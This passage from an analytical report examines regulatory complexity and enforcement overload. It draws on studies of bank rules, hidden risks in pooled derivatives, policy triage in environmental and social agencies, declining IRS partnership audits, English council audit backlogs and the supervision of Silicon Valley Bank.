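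The participants were students working for a few bonus marks on rules much simpler than a modern rulebook, and an experienced supervisor with software would make fewer mistakes. The different counts also tended to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. But the published version of the study found a similar pattern in real banks, according to HEC Paris' *Why Longer Regulations Aren’t Necessarily More Complex* (2026). Colliard and Georg compared their measures with a survey in which the European Banking Authority had asked banks which rules cost them most. The number of rules accounted for 89% of the explained differences in cost, and length for almost none.

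RegData counts words such as "shall" and "must", which is close to counting rules, so these findings give some support to counting restrictions instead of pages. The survey covered only the banks' costs, so the findings don't measure the burden on supervisors.

### How a seller can hide bad assets

Clear rules are of limited use if nobody can tell what a product contains. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes how a seller of derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on the performance of other assets, could hide bad loans in full view of buyers and regulators.

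The seller starts with many classes of loan, such as mortgages in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", in which every loan will default. The seller knows which classes are the lemons, while buyers know only roughly how many to expect. If the seller offered the loans directly, buyers would pay less for all of them to allow for the lemons.

Pooling is the usual remedy. The seller creates many derivatives, each based on loans from several classes, and each pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default. If the seller fills the pools at random, every pool gets a few lemons, which make little difference.

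But the seller can do better by cheating and concentrating the lemons in one pool. Suppose a pool holds 100 loans, each with an even chance of default, and a derivative on it pays nothing if more than 60 default. The derivative fails to pay about 2% of the time with no lemons in the pool, about 3% with two, and about 46% with twenty. If the seller spreads twenty lemons evenly over ten such pools, the expected number of failures is 0.27, compared with 0.61 if all twenty go into one pool. The seller keeps whatever the derivatives do not pay out, so concentrating the lemons is profitable as long as buyers pay the honest price.

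Arora and colleagues call a group of such derivatives a booby trap. The only visible sign is that these derivatives use the same classes of loan more often than chance would suggest. Buyers can see which loans are in every pool, so in principle they can look for this pattern by testing every possible set of lemon classes. But with 1,000 classes, 100 of them lemons, there are more than 10<sup>139</sup> sets to test. A buyer with unlimited computing power could rule out a trap this way, but no real buyer could, and neither could a regulator with the same records.

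The damage depends heavily on the type of derivative. Suppose there are 4,000 classes of loan and 1,000 derivatives, each based on 400 loans, and that someone who bought the loans directly would lose 100 units because of lemons. Under the formulas that Arora and colleagues derive, ignoring constant factors, a buyer of all-or-nothing derivatives would lose about 20 if the pools are random and 200 if they contain a trap. With derivatives that lose value gradually as defaults rise, the buyer would lose about 1 or 10. These gradual derivatives were more common. A hidden trap in them would remove part of the benefit of pooling, but the buyer would still lose less than by buying the loans directly.

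The argument rests on the "densest subgraph assumption", which holds that no efficient algorithm can reliably do better than guess whether a market is honest or rigged, provided that the rigging is faint enough. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The market is represented as a graph with a point for each of *M* derivatives and *N* classes of loan, and *D* lines from each derivative to the classes it uses. In an honest market, all the lines are random. In a rigged one, *m* of the derivatives each have *d* of their lines going to a hidden group of about *n* lemon classes. The main condition for faintness is that (*md*²/*n*)² is much smaller than *MD*²/*N*. The rigging must also involve more than about √*M* derivatives and √*N* lemon classes, with *d* close to √*D*.

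The assumption appears to stand in late 2026, but it is still unproven. In April, *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) described the difficulty of a closely related problem as conjectured. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) explains that researchers often argue such problems are hard by showing that a solution would also solve "planted clique", the task of finding a hidden group of points that are all joined to one another. In September, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) still relied on a conjecture that small groups of this kind are hard to detect.

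One reason for believing in this kind of hardness has weakened. Researchers had often relied on the low-degree conjecture, which is roughly that if a certain family of simple tests fails on such a problem, every efficient algorithm will fail too. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites a 2026 work whose title states that a version of the conjecture is false. A counterexample to the conjecture does not provide a method for finding booby traps, but it makes it harder to justify confidence that no method exists.

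Nobody has shown that sellers rigged derivatives this way before 2008. Arora and colleagues expect historical evidence to be hard to find, because there is no public record of each firm's derivative trades, and in some versions of their model buyers cannot prove the tampering even after the losses arrive. Still, the result shows that complete disclosure does not guarantee that anyone can check the records. By the test of doubling the staff, this is a shortage of understanding, since twice as many analysts or computers would barely reduce the number of sets left to test. Changing the product could help more. Arora and colleagues show that, at least in their simple setting, derivatives can be designed so that a seller cannot rig them.

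### Arguments that regulators cannot follow

Oversight can also fail when an expert could judge the product, but the official in charge cannot and does not want to admit it. Hakenes and Schnabel (2013) modeled this failure in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, with the pre-crisis approval of banks' internal models in mind. In their model, the regulator wants to impose tighter rules on a bad bank and leave a good one alone, but cannot tell which kind he faces. The bank knows which kind it is and looks for arguments against tighter rules.

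Hakenes and Schnabel represent the arguments as balls in an urn. Green balls favour the bank and red ones favour tighter rules. In their example, 80% of a good bank's balls are green, against 20% of a bad bank's. The bank pays for each draw, puts back any red balls, and shows the regulator a green one. The regulator therefore learns little from the green ball alone. But a bad bank needs four times as many draws on average to find one, and some bad banks will decide that the search costs too much.

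Each argument also has a level of complexity between 0 and 1. The bank in the example can produce arguments up to 0.7, and the regulator can refuse to consider any below a minimum he chooses. A higher minimum leaves fewer usable arguments and makes the search harder, which discourages bad banks more than good ones. Half of all banks are good, and the regulator will hold back only if he is at least 60% sure that he has a good one. With no minimum, almost every good bank and 94% of bad banks would find an argument, so seeing one would make him only about 52% sure. With a minimum of 0.432, 99% of good banks and 66% of bad ones find an argument, so seeing one makes him 60% sure.

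This works for a regulator who understands every argument. A less able one cannot judge the more complex arguments, but admitting this would damage his reputation and future salary, so he approves them. The high minimum level of complexity makes his position worse because it excludes the simple arguments he could have judged. As banks become more sophisticated, the minimum rises and he approves more arguments he does not understand.

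Hakenes and Schnabel do not test their theory against data. Regulators may have accepted the banks' models before the crisis because they sincerely believed in them, or because of more ordinary lobbying. But the theory gives a reason to expect that a shortage of understanding will stay hidden, as a shortage of time often does. Patent examiners with too little time granted more patents, and officials who cannot follow an argument may approve more banks, so no backlog builds up to reveal the shortage.

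Hakenes and Schnabel suggest simpler rules, such as capital requirements without risk weights, or higher pay and more expertise for regulators. They also propose protecting officials from career pressure. An agency could start protecting them by accepting "I cannot follow this" as a respectable reason to refuse approval. The bank would then have to make its case clearer.

### Simplifying bank rules in 2025 and 2026

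Regulators in the United States and Europe have recently tried to simplify or loosen their bank rules, and looser rules are not always simpler. In November 2025, American regulators relaxed the leverage limit for the largest banks so that it would act as a backstop to the risk-weighted requirements. The change responds to the complaint that a leverage limit discourages banks from holding safe assets such as government bonds. It also makes those banks' requirements depend more on risk weights, although Haldane and Madouros had argued that a leverage limit was most useful for the largest and most complex banks.

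In December 2025, the European Central Bank proposed merging the EU's various capital buffers (the layers of capital that banks hold above the minimum) into two. If the EU adopts the idea, banks and supervisors will have fewer separate requirements to apply. According to Colliard and Georg's evidence, that matters more than cutting pages. Britain has completed a simpler capital regime for small domestic banks, due to start in January 2027. Small lenders are often exempt from many reporting duties, and HEC Paris reports that they struggle more with the range of concepts in the rules than with the number of rules. A separate regime will help them most if it lets them ignore whole concepts, since a bank has to understand a rule before it can tell that the rule does not apply.

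## Has the capacity to enforce rules grown with the rules?

Governments can add rules without overloading the officials who enforce them, as long as they also hire and equip enough officials. In banking, the number of supervisors grew along with the rulebooks. But in environmental and social policy, where researchers have measured both policies and administrative capacity over four decades, rich democracies adopted many more policies while their capacity stagnated or declined slightly. It is less certain how much harm this did, because the measures of burden and capacity are crude and some agencies have coped well with much more work.

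### Measuring the burden

Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues compared 21 rich democracies from 1976 to 2018. They recorded the policies in each country's national laws, decrees and regulations as pairs of a target and an instrument. A target is something the government acts on, such as lead in petrol, and an instrument is the means it uses, such as a ban or a tax. A country's implementation burden is the share of all possible pairs that it has adopted.

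They illustrate this with an imaginary world that has two targets, carbon dioxide from cars and carbon dioxide from factories, and two instruments, a tax and a compulsory limit. That makes four possible pairs of target and instrument. A government that taxes and limits both sources has adopted all four and scores 1. A government that taxes both but limits neither has adopted two and scores 0.5, as does one that taxes and limits emissions from cars but ignores factories.

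The real list for environmental policy has 50 targets and 13 kinds of instrument, or 650 pairs. Portugal had adopted 2% of them (about 13) in 1976 and 33% (about 215) in 2018. The list for social policy is shorter, with 27 targets and seven instruments, or 189 pairs.

This measure improves on counting pages because a wordier law does not raise the score. But it reveals little about how many hours enforcement takes. In the imaginary world, a few officials might be able to tax both sources, while limits on cars could require a test of every vehicle. A limit on lead in rivers counts as one pair whether a country has ten factories to inspect or ten thousand, and making the limit stricter does not raise the score.

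### Measuring capacity

To measure capacity, Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues combined ten general indicators of how well a state's administration works, such as whether officials apply the law impartially, whether they get their jobs on merit, how much tax the state collects and how good its statistics are. They added an eleventh indicator specific to each policy area. For the environment, it reflects whether a country has bodies such as an environment ministry, and for social policy, it is spending on the administration of employment services. A statistical model then estimates the underlying capacity that best accounts for all eleven.

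The indicators fit together fairly well, with a reliability of 0.78 out of 1 for the environment and 0.79 for social policy. That is reassuring only if they all reflect the ability to handle more work. The appendix to *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* reports a correlation of 0.98 between the social policy score and the rating of how lawfully and impartially officials behave, so the two are almost interchangeable. The indicator specific to environmental bodies has a weight of 0.013 in the model, compared with 0.83 for tax revenue. An environment agency could therefore lose half its inspectors with hardly any effect on its country's score.

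The score would also be slow to reflect the effects of AI. The data end in 2018, before generative AI was widely used. All eleven indicators could also stay the same even if new software let every inspector handle twice as many permits.

To combine burden and capacity, the researchers first express each in standard deviations from its average across all the countries and years (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). They add 10 to both so that neither is negative, divide burden by capacity, subtract 1 and multiply by 10. If a country's burden is *b* standard deviations above average and its capacity is *c* above average, the gap is

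10 × [(10 + *b*)/(10 + *c*) − 1] = 10(*b* − *c*)/(10 + *c*).

Because *c* is small compared with 10, the result is close to *b* − *c*. A gap of 1 therefore means that, relative to the whole sample, a country's burden is about one standard deviation higher than its capacity. In environmental policy, the average country had adopted 14% of the possible pairs, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. A country with average capacity would reach a gap of 1 after adopting about 24% of the pairs, or roughly 153 of the 650.

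### Wide gaps and narrow ones

Earlier research cited by Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues found that the average number of environmental policies in OECD countries quadrupled between the 1980s and the 2010s, while the number of social policies doubled. Over the same decades, capacity mostly stagnated or declined slightly.

Italy had the widest average gap in both areas, at 1.97 for the environment and 2.30 for social policy. Norway had the narrowest for the environment, at −1.65, and Denmark for social policy, at −1.86. But a country with a good administration can still have a wide gap in one area. Norway had the sixth widest in social policy, and the United States had the third widest in environmental policy but one of the narrower gaps in social policy. Ten of the eleven capacity indicators are the same for both areas, so these differences probably come mostly from how many policies each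 country has adopted in each area.

Capacity may lag because politicians get more credit for a new policy than for providing the staff to carry it out. Several bodies and levels of government usually share implementation, so voters find it hard to tell who deserves credit or blame for the results. This adds to the temptation to pass laws for show that Gratton and colleagues describe.

The incentive should be weaker where voters notice failures directly, and the data partly support this. Governments facing closer elections had narrower gaps in social policy, but the closeness of elections made no clear difference in environmental policy. Voters are more likely to notice a late pension payment than a missed factory inspection. Governments with more debt had wider gaps in both areas. EU members had wider gaps in environmental policy, where the EU has produced many rules without necessarily adding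 national staff to enforce them. Gaps were narrower where the people who write policies work more closely with those who carry them out.

### Do wider gaps make policies work less well?

Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues report that policies were generally less effective where the gap was wider, and that at a gap of around 1, additional measures were largely ineffective. The same research group examined environmental policy in the 21 countries from 1976 to 2020 and interviewed 47 officials who implement it. That analysis also found that a wider gap worsened environmental results. Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage*, describe a tipping point beyond which adding policies brings no significant improvement, or even makes existing ones less effective.

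The tipping point is better read as a rough warning than as a threshold for any one country. Taken literally, it would mean that Italy, with an average gap of nearly 2, got almost no benefit from new environmental policies for much of four decades. The pattern could also arise even if the number of policies made no difference. A country whose officials are partial or badly chosen will have a low capacity score, and hence a wide gap, and it may also have dirty rivers because those officials enforce the law badly.

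Kaplaner and colleagues cite a separate study which found that new policies improved results only when capacity grew at the same time. This is somewhat better evidence that the combination of policies and capacity matters. It doesn't explain how an extra policy could make matters worse, rather than simply not being carried out. The proposed explanation is policy triage, in which officials take time from old duties to perform the new one.

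### The Acid Rain Program

Kaplaner and colleagues tested this on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its Acid Rain Program capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and let the plants trade allowances to emit. From 1995 it covered 263 units, mostly at the largest and dirtiest plants, and in 2000 it was due to extend to nearly all plants that burned fossil fuels. The first units were in six of the EPA's ten regions, so for about five years only those six regional offices had the new programme to run. Staff numbers changed in much the same way in those offices as in the other four.

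The researchers followed 4,338 industrial sites that the EPA had inspected at least once, excluding inspections that related only to the new programme. Before 1995, the chance of an inspection followed similar trends in the two groups of regions. Afterwards it fell in the six regions relative to the other four, and the drop reached about 22.6% by the third year. In-person visits fell most. Officials checked slightly more data from their desks, but not enough to make up for the lost visits, and state and local inspectors did not fill the gap either. The difference between the groups closed about a year before the programme reached the other four regions, perhaps because their offices had begun to prepare.

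This is the best evidence that new duties displace old ones, partly because the programme was fairly easy to introduce. Its regulations were mostly procedural, and the pollution controls were affordable. Kaplaner and colleagues also calculate that only a hidden difference in trends at least as large as the biggest one seen before 1995 could cancel the result.

But there were only ten regions, and the researchers estimated the uncertainty as though the sites were independent. A new regional director who disliked inspections could have affected hundreds of sites at once, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than their estimate. They also measured inspections rather than pollution, and some of the visits the EPA dropped may have been the least useful.

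The published version of the study, *Administrative Overload and Policy Triage* (2025), adds 28 interviews in Germany, Italy and Portugal, in which officials described triage as a common response to overload. In the earlier version, an Italian official said that requests from the EU came first, then the ministry, then the provinces, and that everything else waited for "when there is time".

Other agencies may set different priorities. *Triage Bureaucracy* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2025) suggests that some will start with whatever does most harm, some will prefer quick and easy cases, and some will take work in order of arrival. An agency worried about political criticism may favour new policies, or those in the news. In the book's account, triage is more serious the more often an agency makes such choices and the more work it drops as a result. It is mild in a department that answers some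 letters late every August, and severe in an inspectorate that has permanently stopped visiting farms.

### Agencies that drop duties

*Triage Bureaucracy*, by Knill and colleagues, studies agencies in Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and the United Kingdom. Its conclusion reports that between 1976 and 2020, the average environmental policy portfolio in these countries grew by 662%, or about 4.7% a year, while the average social policy portfolio grew by 28.3%, or about 0.6% a year. The environmental figure is so large partly because countries such as Portugal started with very few policies. Administrative resources in both areas stagnated at best, and in many cases fell.

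Triage was more common in environmental agencies than in social ones. Central agencies tended to do either very well or badly, while most local and regional bodies had moderate levels of triage. In the book's chapter *Italy*, Knill and colleagues describe triage as widespread in both policy areas, which fits the country's wide measured gap.

England's Environment Agency, which regulates large industrial sites, waste and water and manages flood defences, is among the most severe cases. In *The United Kingdom*, another chapter of the book, Knill and colleagues report that the agency's inspections of businesses licensed to take water from rivers and other sources fell from 4,539 in 2018 to 2,303 in 2023. The agency now assesses the health of rivers and other waters every six years instead of every year. Figures from a 2020 freedom of information request imply that the average farm could expect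 an inspection once every 263 years.

To save inspectors' time, the agency began an "incident triage project" and told them to concentrate on serious pollution and neglect minor incidents. Officers objected that they usually could not tell how serious an incident was until they went to look. Fewer visits also mean that inspectors find less pollution, and one former employee claimed that senior managers preferred it that way, because finding more would create an expectation that they would act on it.

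The agency had managed well in the early 2000s. European laws on waste water and river quality added to its duties then too, but the government funded the extra work. After 2010 the government cut the agency's funding, and Brexit later brought new tasks, such as running a British emissions trading scheme to replace the European one. Knill and colleagues' count of policies does not include such transfers, because the policy already existed and only the body responsible for it changed.

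Britain's overload is therefore hard to predict from its number of policies. It had the smallest environmental portfolio of the six countries, and one that grew slowly after 2008, yet its main environmental agency was among the most overloaded. Its measured gaps were not especially wide either, ranking thirteenth widest of 21 in environmental policy and eighteenth in social policy. However, these are averages over four decades, which can hide a sharp decline at the end.

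The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, is an even clearer example. The number of British social policies barely changed, but the government merged six benefits into one, called Universal Credit, and required many unemployed people to attend weekly meetings. One caseworker had about 230 claimants, each due a half-hour appointment every week, or 115 hours of appointments in total. Staff were told to put mandatory appointments first. Some requests waited up to a year if the claimant made contact only once, while people who kept calling moved up the queue. Claims involving health conditions often waited too, because they did not count towards the targets used to judge managers.

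One member of staff estimated that the department was ignoring 90% of fraud. Much of this testimony comes from a report by a civil service union, which has an interest in showing that its members are overworked, and a senior manager gave a much calmer account of some late projects. But the calculation about weekly appointments does not depend on anyone's opinion.

### Agencies that cope

The Pensions Regulator, which oversees British workplace pensions, took on a lot more work in the same period without dropping duties. It began supervising public service pension schemes and new kinds of private scheme, including "master trusts", which serve many employers and now make up about 90% of one large part of the market. It has a narrow remit, some income that does not depend directly on government funding, and a good enough reputation to attract skilled staff. The evidence on its performance is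 thinner than that on the Environment Agency's failures, and comes largely from an interview with a staff member, a review by the regulator's parent department, and surveys in which 69% of stakeholders rated its performance as good or very good.

Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency also avoided much triage, although it regulates water, air and waste, as England's Environment Agency does. Knill and colleagues attribute this partly to staff who feel responsible for the policies they carry out and look for better ways of working. They say an agency is also protected when politicians find it hard to blame it for failures and when it has a way to get more money or people as its duties grow. The Irish agency is more independent of ministers than the Environment Agency, which found it harder to answer criticism in public after losing its own website and press office in 2014.

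These explanations are plausible, but they rest on case studies, and some of the conditions said to cause success may also result from it. A well-funded agency, for example, can more easily keep committed staff, and politicians have less to blame it for.

Governments can also widen the gap without adopting any new policy. Knill and colleagues point to the United States, where the Trump administration cut the staff of its foreign aid agency, USAID, by more than 90% in 2025. The administration nominally spared PEPFAR, a large programme against AIDS, but dismantled the payment system that the programme relied on. Staff could no longer run PEPFAR, though a count of policies would still have included it.

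## What happened when overseers ran short of people and time?

Official reports on three cases show in detail how a shortage develops inside a single institution, which measurements of whole countries cannot show. The US tax agency audits very few large partnerships. The auditors of English councils fell years behind. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found many of the weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but did not get them fixed before the bank collapsed in March 2023. Overload contributed to all three, but it explains much less of the bank's failure than of the late council audits.

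### Large partnerships and the US tax agency

A partnership is a business with two or more owners that usually pays no income tax itself. It divides its profits and losses among its partners, who report them on their own tax returns. A partner can be a person, a company or another partnership, which then passes its share on to its own partners. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may therefore have to follow income through many layers to find out who owes tax on it.

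The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Tax Enforcement* (2023) counted the partnerships with at least $100 million in assets and at least 100 partners. Their number rose by nearly 600% between 2002 and 2019, to 20,052. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, because the $100 million threshold stayed the same. Their structures also became much more complicated. In 2002, only 36 had 20 or more layers, and by 2019 more than 6,000 did, almost a third of the total.

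The IRS audited 109 of the 7,865 large partnerships that filed returns for 2007, or 1.4%. For 2019 it audited 54, or 0.3%. Officials blamed the budget, which fell by about 12% after inflation between those years. Over the same period, the number of staff working on audits and tax collection fell by 30%, from 42,334 to 29,701.

Staff cuts explain only part of the decline. If the IRS had still carried out 109 audits in 2019, the growth in partnerships alone would have reduced the rate to 0.54%. If audits had also fallen in line with staff, the IRS would have carried out about 76, a rate of 0.38%. The actual rate, before rounding, was 0.27%. IRS officials told the GAO that they had sometimes chosen to focus on wealthy individuals and particular tax issues instead of large partnerships.

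To audit large partnerships at the 2007 rate in 2019, the IRS would have needed to do about 224 more audits. At an average of 345 examiner hours each, those audits would have taken roughly 77,000 hours, or a year's work for about 45 examiners, not counting the time spent choosing cases. An agency with almost 30,000 people in audit and collection could have found the hours if it had given these audits priority. It would have had more trouble finding people who understood partnership tax.

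Between 2010 and 2018, about 81% of the audits changed nothing on the partnership's return, more than double the share for large corporations. When an audit did change a return, it reduced the partnership's reported income by $264,000 on average. Many of the unchanged returns may have been correct, but some audits end without a result because time runs out. The IRS generally has three years from filing to demand more tax, and the average audit ended 1,090 days after filing, five days short of that limit. The audit took 614 of those days, so it began about 16 months after filing on average.

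The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, cites a more hopeful figure in *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy for Examining Large Partnership Returns* (2026). A study in which the IRS took part found $20 of revenue for every dollar spent on auditing complex partnerships. This is hard to compare with the GAO's result, because the GAO measured changes to the partnerships' reported income and not the tax that partners paid afterwards. A few very large adjustments could also make audits profitable even if most find nothing.

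Hiring more auditors would not remove all of the IRS's difficulty. In *Business in the United States* (2016), Cooper, McClelland and colleagues linked 3.6 million partnership tax returns for 2011, covering nearly every American partnership, to 25 million forms that reported each partner's share. They then wrote an algorithm to follow the money from one partnership to the next. About 20% of the income went to partners they could not classify. About 15%, some of it the same income, passed through circular structures, in which partnerships own one another in a loop, and the algorithm could not determine which partnership had earned it. Allowing for the overlap, the two groups made up 30% of all partnership income, or $200 billion. The final owners may have paid everything they owed, so this is not an estimate of tax evasion. But several of the researchers worked at the Treasury, and if they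 could not trace the income with nearly every partnership's records, an examiner with 345 hours may not be able to either.

### More money, then fewer staff

In 2022 Congress gave the IRS an extra $79.4 billion, including $45.6 billion for enforcement up to 2031. The IRS expected to raise its audit rate for a broader group, partnerships with at least $10 million in assets, from 0.1% for 2019 to 1% for 2026. Congress then took most of the money back. TIGTA's *Snapshot* (2026) puts the cut to enforcement funding at $41.8 billion, and the IRS had spent what remained of it by the end of 2025, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), an article on another TIGTA report. The figures it gives for each fiscal year, which ends in September, do not move together:

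| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Partnership audits started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Revenue from audits of all taxpayers | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |

New partnership audits fell by two-thirds in 2024, although staff numbers rose by 35%. TIGTA attributes the fall partly to a reorganisation, staff moves and delays in training. Hiring can reduce an agency's output at first, and the IRS workforce was cut before the new staff could have made much difference. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) counts 31,273 people who left the IRS, or arranged to leave, between January 2025 and January 2026, as the Trump administration sought to shrink the federal workforce. They included about a third of the revenue agents, who carry out audits. By January 2026, audit and collection staff had fallen to 17,517.

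The agency also moved 1,173 employees from other units to its taxpayer service division for the 2026 filing season, a form of policy triage that favoured the work the public notices first. More than half of them held senior grades, and the IRS told them to work as contact representatives, who answer taxpayers' questions by phone, or as managers.

In October 2023 the IRS sent 483 letters to partnerships whose balance sheets did not add up, asking for an explanation. It got no reply from 163 and rejected the replies of another 182. Two experts were supposed to review each reply at the same time, but the agency was short of staff, so they reviewed it one after the other. In April 2024 the IRS decided not to audit any of the 345 partnerships with unexplained discrepancies, because too little time remained before the three-year limit and its staff had to work on other cases, including 82 very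 large partnerships that an AI model had helped to select.

This limit also hides the shortfall. Unaudited returns do not pile up, because the IRS can generally no longer act on them after three years. Total enforcement revenue fell by only 5% in 2025, since 87% of it came from collecting taxes that the IRS already knew people owed. TIGTA cites an estimate that income from partnerships and similar entities accounts for $42 billion a year of underreported tax, and warns that this may be too low because sophisticated schemes are hard to detect in audits.

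The audit rate for partnerships with at least $10 million in assets fell from 2.7% for 2011 to less than 0.1% for 2023, while the number of these partnerships more than doubled, to 334,686. The 2023 rate may rise a little as the IRS opens later audits, but the unit responsible for these partnerships lost more than a fifth of its 1,079 staff in 2025. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, November 2026) reported TIGTA's view that total IRS staffing was in line with its historical level, but that the rapid cuts had removed many experienced people. This loss matters a great deal for partnership audits, because the IRS was short of expertise in them even before the cuts.

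### Late audits of English councils

Late audits are easier to see, because councils have a deadline for publishing their audited accounts. Until 2015, a public body called the Audit Commission was responsible for auditing English councils. The government abolished it and left councils to appoint private firms. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Spending watchdog warns on backlog of audit opinions in local government*, the minister responsible, Eric Pickles, looked forward to "armchair auditors", members of the public who would examine their councils' spending.

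Councils and other local bodies published 97% of their accounts for 2015–16 on time with an auditor's opinion, but only 45% of those for 2019–20, according to the National Audit Office. Its *Progress update* (2023) gives 9% for 2020–21 and 12% for 2021–22. The deadline for 2021–22 was two months later, so the small improvement may not be real. By the end of November 2022, auditors had yet to issue 632 opinions, some of them for earlier years. Only about 1% of the 2022–23 accounts met the deadline, according to Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), the company that appoints auditors for most English councils.

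The pandemic made the delays worse, but they had begun by the 2017–18 accounts. Almost all audits were still on time in the first year after the Audit Commission closed, so its abolition did not cause an immediate collapse, but it did leave the system without clear leadership. When Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called the backlog "unacceptably high" in June 2023, the department for local government was formally in charge. The audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, was due to take on a "shadow" leadership role until its planned successor took over. The UK Government set out this arrangement in its reply to the committee, eight years after the abolition.

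Each audit took more work, although the number of councils had not grown. PSAA's *If you can’t deliver improved timeliness of audits* attributes late audits to a shortage of skilled auditors, more demanding auditing rules, and councils' growing use of unusual transactions that need detailed examination. Councils' finance departments were also short of staff, so auditors waited longer for the information they needed.

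Auditors also had a reason to be slow. In January 2022 the Financial Reporting Council fined a firm over a local public audit for the first time, and The MJ, a magazine for council managers, reports that this affected how auditors behaved. A firm that fears a fine will want more evidence before it signs, even if that delays the accounts. The regulator was trying to improve audit quality but probably added to the backlog.

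### Clearing the backlog without doing the audits

The government dealt with the backlog by setting legal cut-off dates. Auditors had until 13 December 2024 to finish every outstanding audit up to 2022–23, and until 28 February 2025 for 2023–24. An auditor who still lacked enough evidence had to issue a disclaimer of opinion, stating that they could not tell whether the accounts were right. Auditors could therefore clear old cases from the backlog without completing the audits.

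A disclaimer is at least more honest than a hurried approval. When an overworked patent examiner grants a weak patent, nothing shows that the search was short, whereas anyone reading the accounts can see a disclaimer. But a disclaimer also makes later audits harder. Each year's accounts start from the previous year's closing balances, so an auditor who cannot rely on those balances has to check them again or disclaim part of the next opinion too. PSAA's *Audit Contract Monitoring Report 2023/24* warns that a council may need several years to get back to a normal opinion.

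The missing audits also affected the national accounts, which combine the finances of the whole UK public sector. The National Audit Office, which checks these accounts, disclaimed its opinion on them for the first time for 2022–23, when only 43 of England's 426 councils had supplied reliable data, as Eichler (2024) reported for the news site LocalGov. *Council audit backlog prevents national accounts sign off* (Eichler, 2025) reports that the next year only 16 of 407 councils submitted adequate audited figures, while 224 used unaudited accounts and 167 sent nothing. HFMA's *Council audit delays hitting NHS* reports that the delays also affected the health service, citing the same report that counted the 632 missing opinions. Some auditors work for both councils and health bodies, and health bodies need some of the councils' financial information.

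The government acknowledged that cut-off dates would not repair the system. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Local Audit Backlog in England* (2025), it called the system "broken" and pointed to a strategy to overhaul it. Its plans include a Local Audit Office to oversee local audits, which would restore a central public body about a decade after the government closed the last one. Councils and auditors were still working to the cut-off dates in 2026, because the dates continue for accounts up to 2027–28.

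### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mostly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of the deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to take their money out as soon as they doubted the bank. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the authorities closed the bank the next day. The federal deposit insurer first estimated the cost to its fund at about $20 billion.

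The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of the US banking sector grew by 37% while the Fed's supervisory staff fell by 3%, so each supervisor had about 41% more assets to oversee on average. Silicon Valley Bank grew much faster than the sector, from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later.

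This growth moved the bank into the Fed's group for larger institutions in 2021, where a new team supervised it under a more demanding rating system. The team took time to learn about the bank and did not issue its first ratings under that system until summer 2022. More supervisors might have shortened the handover.

But the supervisors had already found many problems. In late 2021 they told the bank about six weaknesses in how it managed its liquidity. In May 2022 they criticised its board, its risk management and its internal audit. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The supervisors had spent more than half a year preparing an informal enforcement agreement without finishing it. They also planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they did so.

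The review blames the bank's managers most directly, but it also concludes that supervisors underestimated the severity of the problems and did not press hard enough for repairs. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Barr favoured stricter regulation, and his predecessor, Randal Quarles, denied that his own policies had weakened supervision. The open findings are stronger evidence than the interviews because supervisors wrote the findings before anyone knew the bank would fail.

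In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told staff that the Board's supervision division in Washington would shrink by about 30%, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. The plan did not cover examiners at the Fed's regional banks, who do most of the direct supervision. That autumn the Fed also told supervisors to concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. The same instruction might have helped before Silicon Valley Bank failed, if it had made the interest-rate problem stand out among 31 findings. But it might also have discouraged supervisors from criticising the bank's board and risk management, which were among its weaknesses.

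### Load, budgets and incentives

The workload grew differently in each case. The IRS had many more partnerships to oversee, and more complicated ones. Council auditors had no more councils to audit, but each audit took longer. One bank supervised by the Fed tripled in size in two years. Growth in the number of partnerships accounts for somewhat more than half of the fall in the IRS's audit rate between 2007 and 2019, if one compares the proportional changes. No similar calculation is possible for the council auditors or the Fed.

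Budgets mattered most at the IRS, where Congress sets the funding and took back most of the extra enforcement money. But the agency also chose which taxpayers to audit, and assigning 45 more examiners to large partnerships would have shifted only a small share of its staff. The Fed pays for its operations from its own income, not from a budget set by Congress, so the fall in its supervisory staff was largely its own choice. In England, money alone could not have cleared the backlog quickly, because firms would first have had to find or train auditors who understood council accounts.

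Incentives were probably decisive at Silicon Valley Bank. Doubling the number of supervisors might have produced the findings sooner, but the Fed had months to act on the findings it already had. The Fed was slowest at acting on what it knew, while the English auditors got stuck earlier, when gathering and judging evidence.

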